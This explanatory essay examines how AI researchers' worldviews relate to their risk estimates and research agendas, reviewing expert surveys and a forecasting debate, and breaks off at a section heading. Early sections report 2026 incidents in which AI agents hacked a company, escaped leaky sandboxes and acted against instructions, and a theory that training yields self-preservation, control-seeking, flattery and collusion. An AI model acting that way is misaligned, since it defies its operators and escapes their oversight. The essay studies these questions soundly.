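# How the worldviews of AI researchers shape the risks and research agendas they prioritize

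## What a worldview commitment is and where it can enter research

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers deserve attention. Some spend their careers on the possibility that advanced systems will escape human control and end human life. Others study how systems already in use treat people unfairly. Still others think the worst mistake would be to build AI too slowly. They disagree even though they can all read the same papers and news, so something besides the evidence probably influences them. Their general beliefs and values may do so, and so may their employers and the people they spend time with.

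A good first example is Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI. In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, caused a series of security incidents. In July, agents run by OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes LeCun as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to confine them were "leaky and horribly designed". Bengio, however, said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that agents had acted "in unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions".

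Both men could be right, because an agent can pursue the task its operators set and still break the rules they attached to it. They disagree about what causes the misbehaviour, and therefore about what will happen next. LeCun attributes it to bad engineering and calls it "totally preventable". Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, attributes it to the way developers train the models. A model first learns to imitate text written by people who were pursuing goals, and then learns by trial and error, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The finished system behaves as if it were seeking goals of its own, though Bengio adds that this is shorthand and implies nothing about consciousness. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful steps toward almost any goal, so he expects that such misbehaviour could grow more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers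 change the training.

Their research differs accordingly. LeCun founded a company, AMI Labs. He wants a new kind of system that understands the physical world and predicts what to do next in it (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design and will not scheme against its users.

### Four kinds of commitment

A worldview commitment is a general belief or value that a person holds before meeting a particular piece of evidence about AI, and that affects how the person reads that evidence. The commitment can itself be informed by experience. LeCun and Bengio, for example, have each spent decades building neural networks, and their views of them draw on that work. But each man already held his view by July 2026 and interpreted that month's events through it. A commitment differs from a risk estimate, which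 is a person's stated probability or ranking of a harm from AI, and from a research agenda, which is the set of problems that a researcher or group chooses to work on.

Some commitments concern what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their answers clustered around two pictures of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. These labels are useful, but the "tool" cluster includes the opinion that people overstate catastrophic risks, which is already a risk judgment. Testing whether the picture produces the judgment requires measuring the two separately.

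A second kind of commitment is about how the world changes. In Seoul LeCun argued that AI advances gradually, in many fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and take over. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, divides current opinion along similar lines. Some people expect AI to be, for now, "only" as large an upheaval as the industrial revolution or the internet, so they naturally ask how everyone can share in it. Others think AI able to destroy the world might be less than three years away, which naturally leads them to ask why anybody is still building it. Beliefs about how the world changes can combine in any way with beliefs about what AI is. For example, a person may think of AI as a mere tool, expect it to arrive abruptly, and fear whoever owns it.

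A belief about machines or about history sets a prior, the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, while a moral view determines how much an outcome matters once its probability is settled. Longtermism, the view that affecting the far future is a key moral priority of our time, gives enormous weight to even a small chance of extinction. Someone who puts justice for the living first may estimate the same small chance and still think researchers should give priority to a biased system already in use.

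The last kind of commitment is political or religious. It covers how far a person trusts governments, companies or markets with a powerful technology, and what the person thinks human history is for. Scholars dispute whether some beliefs about AI and the far future count as religious.

### The three camps

People who share commitments tend to form camps, loose groups that also share venues and opponents. Three camps matter most in arguments about AI risk.

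The AI safety community consists of researchers and funders who focus mainly on loss of control and catastrophe from advanced AI. Their most serious concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The community draws heavily on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by comparing causes with evidence and calculation.

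Researchers in the AI ethics community focus mainly on bias, injustice, labour and concentrated power in AI systems already in use. A safety researcher might trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher is more likely to trace it to the institutions and inequalities behind the system. Relations between the two groups have often been poor. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that many ethics researchers were outraged in 2023 when safety advocates circulated public letters calling for a pause in AI research.

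Accelerationists believe, on moral or cosmic grounds, that humanity should develop AI as fast as possible. They consider delay harmful because it postpones whatever good AI would do.

Most AI researchers belong to none of these camps. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Only 6,442, about 6%, passed a filter for safety or ethics research, and those split almost evenly between the two. Papers are a rough proxy for researchers, since someone worried about AI may publish on other topics. Still, three of the twelve conferences specialise in safety, security or ethics, so the share at a general AI conference is probably lower.

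Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the simple view that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Work on bias and privacy would then plainly qualify, yet safety researchers often treat it as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's borders affect what its members read, who they work with and which experts politicians consult. A worldview commitment that shapes those borders can therefore influence people who have never thought about it.

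### From commitment to agenda

In the simplest account, a worldview commitment affects a researcher's risk estimate, which then affects their research agenda. For example, someone who pictures AI as a goal-seeking agent assigns a high probability to loss of control, and so works on preventing it.

Each link needs its own evidence, because people can agree on one and disagree on the next. In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) describes such a split within the AI safety community. Both sides fear superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Supporters of SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") think that a company that shares this fear must stop building at once, whatever its rivals do, and that its employees should resign and warn the public. Alexander also wants a global pause, but in case it fails, he wants safety-minded companies to be ahead so that they can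 use their lead to make the most advanced systems safe just before releasing them. Buterin replies that this fallback amounts to saying "we are the good guys" and racing ahead. The two sides disagree about whether a pause is attainable and who can be trusted with power. A view about who can be trusted with power is a political commitment, and it enters after the risk estimate, when people choose what to do.

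Suppose a survey finds that researchers who see AI as an agent also give high risk estimates and work on control, as the chain predicts. At least three other processes would produce the same pattern.

A researcher's agenda may shape his beliefs, as Bengio says happened to him. In an open letter to AI researchers, he recalls that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings out of "motivated reasoning", because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm (*Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, 2026). A sceptic could suspect the same of his present work. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin", and he credited his own latest research. That research may give him good reason for optimism, but as the founder of an institute that needs staff and money he also has a motive for it, and outsiders cannot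 easily tell the two apart.

Another possibility is selection, where people who already hold a view join the group that holds it. If only worried people apply to safety programmes, safety researchers will be worried even if the work changes no one's mind. Selection can also make otherwise unrelated beliefs correlate. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge. If a fellowship like that attracts people who both care about the far future and expect AI soon, the two views will go together in the data even though neither leads to the other.

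The belief and the agenda may instead have a common cause, such as training or an employer. An engineer who has spent ten years securing networks may well see a rogue agent as a security failure and also prefer to work on security. The engineer's view of AI as a tool would then result from the training and have no influence of its own on the agenda.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A single survey cannot separate these processes, because it records belief and agenda at the same moment. Repeated surveys of the same people over several years can separate them better. If commitments in the first year predict who later changes topic, that supports the view that commitments shape agendas. If people take up a topic first and their beliefs then shift to fit it, the agenda is probably shaping the beliefs.

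Natural experiments, in which a person's situation changes for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, would provide even stronger evidence. For example, a company might dissolve a safety team to save money and move its members to product work. If their risk estimates then fell while those of similar colleagues elsewhere held steady, safety work had probably been keeping their estimates higher. A sudden public event can test the first link of the chain if somebody recorded people's commitments beforehand. One can then see whether people with different pictures of AI draw different lessons from the event. LeCun and Bengio did so in 2026, but two people are too few to generalize from.

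People most often cite changes of view, and whether a belief came before a job, as evidence. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, uses such evidence against the theory that AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share price or shut out competitors. Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, was already debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no company and no job in technology. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise it, so that he could warn about AI. Amodei's history is good evidence that owning a company did not create his belief. It is not evidence against selection, and roughly fits it, because his worry came before his career. It also doesn't show whether running a company now affects which remedy he prefers.

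Resignations have a similar limit. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) still writes that humanity may not survive the arrival of superintelligent systems, so the belief evidently did not depend on a salary from Anthropic. But Benton was moving to METR, which evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems, and so stayed in the same camp.

### Shared habits and shared values

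Much of what a researcher takes for granted is shared by a group. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina did fieldwork in a molecular biology laboratory and a high-energy physics laboratory, and concluded that the two fields differ in how they make knowledge as well as in what they study. She called them epistemic cultures, "cultures that create and warrant knowledge". Kruse and Silvast, in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, stress that she was interested in the instruments, methods and approaches behind a field's findings, and that different ones would have produced different knowledge. In AI, this idea suggests looking at what each research community accepts as proof of harm. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them about "human research", studies that collect data directly from people. Nearly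 everyone saw some value in it, but researchers with a technical focus tended to value it less. The sample came largely from one conference, so the sizes of such differences may not carry over to the whole field. Still, it is plausible that a harm that shows up mainly in interviews will look poorly documented to someone who trusts benchmarks, whatever that person's politics.

The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn went further and argued that even scientists with the same training and standards can reasonably disagree. His *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Each is imprecise, and they often conflict. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than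 their ores do. Chemists had to decide which success mattered more, and they could not make that choice on accuracy alone. Kuhn therefore treats the five criteria as shared values that guide a choice but don't determine it. LeCun's and Bengio's accounts of the 2026 incidents fit this description fairly well. Bengio's has broad scope, since one mechanism covers flattery, self-preservation and collusion between agents. LeCun's is simpler and is consistent with what engineers already know about faulty software.

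John Norton objects to Kuhn's word "values" in notes for the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011). He argues that people choose values, whereas facts constrain them, so Kuhn's account would fit a cult with elaborate doctrines as well as it fits physics. On his view, Kuhn leaves out that some of the criteria lead toward truth. An inconsistent theory cannot be true, and accurate predictions are a sign that a theory is on the right track. Norton concedes that simplicity is harder to defend. This serious objection limits how far Kuhn can excuse a standing disagreement about AI. LeCun's account implies that well-built sandboxes will end the incidents, while Bengio's implies that the incidents could worsen with capability even where the engineering is competent. Events can favour one expectation over the other, though slowly, because capabilities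 and sandboxes will improve at the same time.

### Why a belief's origin does not settle its truth

People on all sides use talk of worldviews to discredit their opponents. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. Even if he is right about their motives, that does not make them wrong about AI. Kuhn gives an example from the history of astronomy. Copernicus's sun-centred system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kepler must have had reasons other than accuracy for preferring it, and Kuhn observes that without such reasons nobody would have made the improvements that vindicated it.

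A worldview commitment's influence on an opinion affects how much others should learn from that opinion. If a researcher would have given the same risk estimate whatever happened in 2026, the estimate provides no information about that year's events, and an outsider who wants to know whether AI is dangerous has to examine the arguments and incidents directly. This applies whether the researcher is certain of safety or of doom.

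## What surveys show about researchers' values and their risk judgments

If researchers' worldviews influence their risk estimates, researchers with different worldviews should judge AI's dangers differently. Surveys can show whether they do, but not whether the worldview or the judgment came first.

*Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), a doctoral study, comes closest to directly testing how worldview relates to views on AI, because it asked AI scientists about their politics and religion as well as about AI. Field asked experts whether they see AI as a tool or as an agent. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey, asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive work, is inevitable. Three more surveys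 reveal much about how experts judge risk but little about their worldviews. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), conducted for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, collected estimates of the probability of human extinction. Pew Research Center’s *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers hopes and worries more broadly, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) had a panel of experts rate 24 risks.

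| Survey | Fielded | Who received it | Answers analysed (response rate) | Main question about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao | March–April 2022 | US-based authors of AI papers from 2010–2020 | 2,199 (8%) | How likely is AI to cause each of five harms? |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | What is the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment? |
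| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints from 2020–2024, worldwide | 4,260 (7.6%) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Pew Research Center | August–October 2024 | US-based authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences | 1,013 | Will AI affect the United States well or badly over 20 years? |
| Field | Not given | Mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | 111 (about 10%) | Do you agree with each of nine statements about advanced AI? |
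| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | International AI experts | 272 | How likely is each level of harm within five years? |

### Politics, religion and trust in science

Bao had scientists rate how likely AI is to bring about five benefits and five harms, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). The harms were worse inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties, lost jobs, and a change in what it means to be human. Bao left the last harm out of the final risk score because it did not fit cleanly with the others. The scientists also placed themselves on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, once for economic issues and once for social ones. Bao measured deference to scientific authority by how much they agreed that "scientists know best what is good for the public".

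Conservative scientists and those who deferred more to scientific authority saw less risk and more benefit in AI. Scientists who considered science the best route to knowledge also saw more benefit, but not noticeably less risk. The political differences are modest. Bao estimates that a scientist who is very conservative on both scales scores about three quarters of a point lower on risk than an otherwise similar colleague who is very liberal on both.

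Another measure of the size of such an effect is the share of variance explained. If someone guessed the average risk score, 4.8, for every scientist, the typical error (the standard deviation) would be about 1.1 points. The variance is the average of the squared errors, here about 1.2. A statistical model that uses each person's age, politics and so on reduces the average squared error, and the variance explained is the percentage reduction. Bao's whole model explains 10.2% of the variance in perceived risk, which lowers the typical error only from 1.10 to about 1.04 points. Values, meaning politics and the two attitudes to science, contribute 4.6 of those 10.2 percentage points. For perceived benefit, they contribute 8.6 of 11.8 percentage points.

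Values therefore explain more than anything else Bao measured, yet about nine tenths of the differences between scientists remain unexplained. This is partly because the scientists mostly shared the same politics, so politics could not explain much of their disagreement. They averaged 2.2 on the social scale and 2.6 on the economic one, both left of the midpoint. However, Bao entered values into the model before news habits, so any explanatory power the two share was attributed to values. Attention to political news was the strongest single predictor of perceived risk, ahead of either political scale. Following the news may make scientists worry, or worried scientists may follow the news more closely.

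The choice of harms matters more here. No item covered extinction or loss of control. The four harms in the final score were inequality, concentrated power, threatened liberties and lost jobs, and most of these are traditional concerns of the left. The benefits included a stronger economy, greater national security and help against terrorism, which conservatives tend to stress. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect what liberals and conservatives care about in general. Bao's data would not show whether a conservative who worries little about inequality fears a rogue AI.

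Religion made little difference. Bao sorted the scientists into five groups by their pattern of answers about risk and benefit, and the groups' average scores for religious guidance ranged only from 1.86 to 2.15 on a five-point scale. The only statistically significant difference was that the group that saw high risk and low benefit was slightly less religious than the group that saw low risk and high benefit. These scores call for caution because the printed questionnaire asks how important religion is in the respondent's life and offers four answers, not five. Bao also left religion out of the models that explain variance. The survey asked about ordinary religion, so it doesn't show whether some beliefs about AI work like a religion for people who would call themselves secular.

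The sizes of the five groups are less certain than the correlations. In the dissertation, 41% of the scientists are ambivalent (seeing both high risk and high benefit), 23% are supportive, 21% are sceptical, 9% are ambiguous and 6% are indifferent. Bao, Calice and Brossard published an article from the same survey in 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues report its figures as 40.9% ambivalent and 20.6% positive, which are close to the dissertation's, but only 9.5% sceptical, 28.8% ambiguous and 0.2% indifferent. Because the survey is the same, the difference must come from how the scientists were grouped. The large ambivalent group is probably real, since it appears in both versions, but the share of sceptics depends heavily on the method.

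Gender divides experts too, at least over AI's benefits. Among the experts Pew Research Center surveyed, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Men in Bao's sample also saw somewhat more benefit than other scientists did, though not significantly more or less risk. In the London survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their chief worry. Gender may affect which harms a person has encountered, though it is not itself a worldview commitment. It may also be linked to specialty. Pew recruited from conferences on ethics and identity as well as technical ones, and if more of the women came from the ethics and identity conferences, differences in field would explain some of the gap.

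### Tools and agents

Field's respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. Field identified these two clusters of views, tool and agent, from the correlations between answers. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together. Field connected two statements when their correlation was at least .25 in size and unlikely to be due to chance.

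This procedure groups statements rather than people, and many respondents seem to have drawn on both perspectives. In the sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that the public debate exaggerates a danger and still want competent people to work on it.

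Safety researchers in this sample differed from their colleagues mainly in doubting that people could stop a dangerous AI and in thinking that today's methods might lead to one. They averaged 1.29 on the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 2.93 for academics, and 3.57 on the statement that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, compared with 2.40 for academics. They differed much less on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, averaging 3.71, compared with 3.35 for academics and 3.36 for people in industry. This smaller gap suggests that picturing AI as an agent is not what makes safety researchers worry.

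Those averages come from at most ten people, since safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample. All nine averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. So small a group, mostly from one fellowship, cannot represent a research community, and the pattern justifies a larger study but little else.

Field proposes that scepticism about catastrophic risk may come less from disagreeing with safety arguments than from never having encountered them. As evidence, Field tested respondents' familiarity with technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea Bengio relies on, that self-preservation and control are useful for almost any goal. Respondents who were more familiar with this term tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −.23. Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low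 concern is strong, but this correlation is weak, since familiarity with the term explains about 5% of the variance in agreement (the square of the correlation).

The abstract also understates how many experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" the term, but in the results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew at least a little about it, and the remaining 63% included both people who had never heard of it and people who had only heard of it.

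Even a strong correlation between knowing AI safety concepts and worrying about AI would not show which causes the other. Reading about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it. Safety researchers could account for much of the correlation, since they know the terms and worry more than other respondents. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could just as well argue that worry comes from not knowing enough about how the systems work.

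Field's survey included one moral statement, that some present or future AIs may deserve moral consideration for their own sake. In this sample, 57% agreed, and agreement had little correlation with respondents' other beliefs, including fear of AIs and confidence in controlling them. The statement is only about what AIs may be owed, so the answers don't measure how much weight respondents give to future generations or to justice.

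### The belief that AGI is inevitable

The London survey avoids one of the problems with the tool and agent clusters, because it measured a belief about AI's future separately from worry about it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. They did not define AGI, so people could agree while thinking of different systems and different timelines. They also cite a smaller survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The two results are compatible if many researchers expect AGI to come eventually, by some other method.

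Researchers who thought AGI inevitable had different worries from those who did not. Asked for their biggest worry, 5% of the believers mentioned existential risk or alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want), compared with 1% of the non-believers. Only 2% of the believers mentioned hype, compared with 10% of the non-believers. This makes sense, since someone who doubts that AGI will come has little reason to fear it and would understandably be annoyed by people who promise it. Believers also mentioned privacy more often, by 5% to 2%, which is harder to explain. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as the kind of AI they work on.

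Believers were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Belief in inevitable AGI is thus associated with both the main fear of the AI safety community and the main demand of the accelerationists, though some believers may fear AGI while others want it soon. Believers named that fear more often (5% against 1%), but about 95% of them named some other worry. Expecting AGI seems to raise the stakes without settling whether to hurry or slow down. That must depend on something else, perhaps a view about how controllable AGI will be or how much harm delay would do.

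### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

Two findings from these surveys seem to contradict each other, and people who argue about AI risk can cite whichever suits them. O'Donovan and colleagues report that only 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk. Grace and colleagues report that half of the researchers they asked gave at least a 5% probability to AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

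The London figure comes from 3,718 answers that respondents wrote in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. Karanam, the main coder of the answers, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share for existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

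With so many categories, each is bound to be small. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0% of answers, advanced AI for 2.0%, safety in general for 1.6% and the disempowerment of humans for 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12%, since some answers may be counted twice. That is a minority, but larger than any single category in the table. Concerns about how people use AI can be combined in the same way, and malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use together account for nearly a quarter of answers. Karanam writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because more people worried about controlling future AI.

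Even with perfect categories, the two questions would measure different things. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and a 90% chance that it will flood elections with misinformation. This person would put the probability of extinction at 5% but may well name misinformation as their biggest worry. If every researcher answered this way, the first survey would find a median (the middle answer when all answers are ranked by size) of 5%, and the second would find that nobody puts extinction first.

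In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserve over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. The survey's estimates of the probability of extinction came from respondents drawn from the same population.

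A person's answer to the top-worry question depends on both how likely they think each outcome is and how much they think it matters. How much it matters to them depends on moral views such as longtermism. The probability question measures only judgments of likelihood, so its answers cannot be used to infer what anyone would choose to work on.

Answers to another question in the AI Impacts survey suggest that many researchers consider a risk important without making it a research priority. Respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will carry out people's requests to the letter, even when the result is not what they wanted. More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today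 than other problems.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to how AI Impacts framed its survey. They note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if their expertise let them see the future. In their view, this hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The objection has some merit, because a researcher who has never thought about extinction still has to enter a number, and 5% is a convenient way to express "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

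Some of the objection is unfair, though. Grace and colleagues say that AI experts are not experts in forecasting, and they warn against treating the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. They kept the survey invitation vague to avoid attracting people with a particular interest in risk. They also asked about good outcomes, and 68% of respondents thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good results than bad ones. The eleven developments they asked about included bias and authoritarian control.

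The London team's question about worries does not fully support the conclusion O’Donovan and colleagues draw from it, that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. Half of their respondents thought AGI inevitable, and people who expect a radical technology can still worry first about who will misuse it.

### How the wording changes the answer

Researchers' probabilities also depend on how someone asks for them, a phenomenon known as a framing effect. Grace and colleagues gave three versions of the extinction question to different groups, chosen at random:

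| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome as in the first version, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row is odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the group that read the narrower question gave higher numbers, probably because naming a specific cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version, but the groups' answers cannot all be a good guide to what researchers believe.

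The means in the table are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. A writer can therefore quote the mean of 16% to alarm readers or the median of 5% to reassure them, both from the same question. The answers were so spread out, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points in the first version, that neither number describes a typical view very well.

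Forecasts of progress were just as sensitive. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked the same question about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the team could not fully explain the 69-year gap. People who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of difficulties. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it included examples of unlikely events with their odds.

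Framing effects make it harder to trace a risk estimate to a worldview. If changing a few words can double the median estimate, two camps who answered differently worded questions may differ because of the wording. Comparisons are safer within one survey, where everyone sees the same wording or receives a version at random. Even then, an accelerationist and a safety researcher probably have different things in mind when they read "advanced AI".

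The definition of a catastrophe matters as well. Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of financial damage. Humanity has survived many events on that scale, and a severe enough cyberattack could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone. These estimates are therefore not directly comparable with the median of 5% for extinction, which had no time limit.

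The study is still valuable because it is recent and put the concerns of different camps on a single scale. Among the five most severe risks, the experts gave the highest probability of catastrophe, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes both misuse by people and systems pursuing the wrong goals. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to suppose that organisations and governments adopt practical safeguards, the probability of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks. Two of them, dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks, are typical concerns of the safety community. The other three, concentrated power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm, are closer to the concerns of the AI ethics community. As a group, then, the experts did not treat the two sets of risks as competing.

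Experts with different commitments may have ranked the risks differently, but the team reported only aggregate ratings, so nobody can tell from them. The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their ratings. This removes disagreements that come from misunderstanding a definition. But because the experts see one another's views before giving their final answers, the results are weaker evidence of what each of them believed at the start.

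### Who answers

Most of the researchers who received these surveys did not respond. Grace and colleagues had the highest response rate of the four surveys in the table, at 15%. They offered everyone $50 after a trial showed that the payment brought in substantially more responses. The London survey's figure of 7.6% overstates its response rate because it counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses that O’Donovan and colleagues analysed came from about 4% of the people they emailed.

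A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. Bao checked for this by comparing scientists who answered the first email with those who needed up to three reminders, on the assumption that reluctant respondents resemble people who never respond. The groups did not differ in age, gender or attention to the news, although engineers were more common among the last to answer. Grace and colleagues also looked for bias and found none large enough to change their results much. These checks are reassuring about the characteristics the researchers could compare, but less so about interest in AI risk, which is hard to measure in people who have not replied.

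Self-selection might have a large effect on risk estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard University an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers had given in 2023. Besides the audience's interest in the subject, the study lists several possible reasons for the difference: the question had an extra phrase about AI development continuing unimpeded, people chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

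People who attend such an event are not a sample of AI researchers, but the same process can affect expert surveys in milder form. Field's use of a safety fellowship and Pew's use of ethics conferences are both reasonable, but each brings in people who had already decided that a certain kind of risk deserved their time. This selection usually distorts correlations within a sample, such as the one between conservatism and lower perceived risk, less than it distorts averages, but it can distort both. If liberals answer a survey about AI's social effects whatever they think of AI, while conservatives answer only when they are enthusiastic about it, the survey will overstate the political divide.

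## How background assumptions produce different probabilities of catastrophe

Surveys don't show whether two people who disagree about AI would still disagree after weeks of argument. To test this, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, paid 22 people with very different estimates of AI risk to debate one another for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (a version of which appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025) that the two sides finished almost as far apart as they had started. The median sceptic's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

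The project grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the institute rewarded 169 people for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events a year or two ahead. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other. Scott Alexander and other readers suspected that many participants had never been properly introduced to the arguments for AI risk, and that a few months was too little time to discuss them alongside dozens of other questions. The 2023 project was partly meant to test that suspicion.

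### Who took part, and who paid

The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the tournament, where each had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had argued well. The institute began its search for the eleven concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that is close to effective altruism and that funded the project. It then searched more widely for safety researchers and well-informed generalists likely to give a figure above 10%.

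If the funding biased the exercise, it probably did so in favour of the concerned group. The sceptics had to read a series of essays on AI risk and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended, and most of them attended question sessions with risk experts, one of whom came from Open Philanthropy. They also spent a median of 80 hours on the exercise, compared with 31 for the concerned group. This makes it more striking that the sceptics barely changed their estimates.

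The recruitment limits the findings in other ways. The institute picked people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them is not evidence of how divided AI researchers are in general. Nearly all the sceptics were professional-grade forecasters and all the concerned participants were domain experts, so any difference in how the groups reason could come as easily from their training as from an earlier belief about the world.

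The definition of catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive would not count.

The debate contributed little even to the small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the new attention to AI risk from governments and the public that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates for substantive reasons and four lowered them.

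### Do the two sides understand each other?

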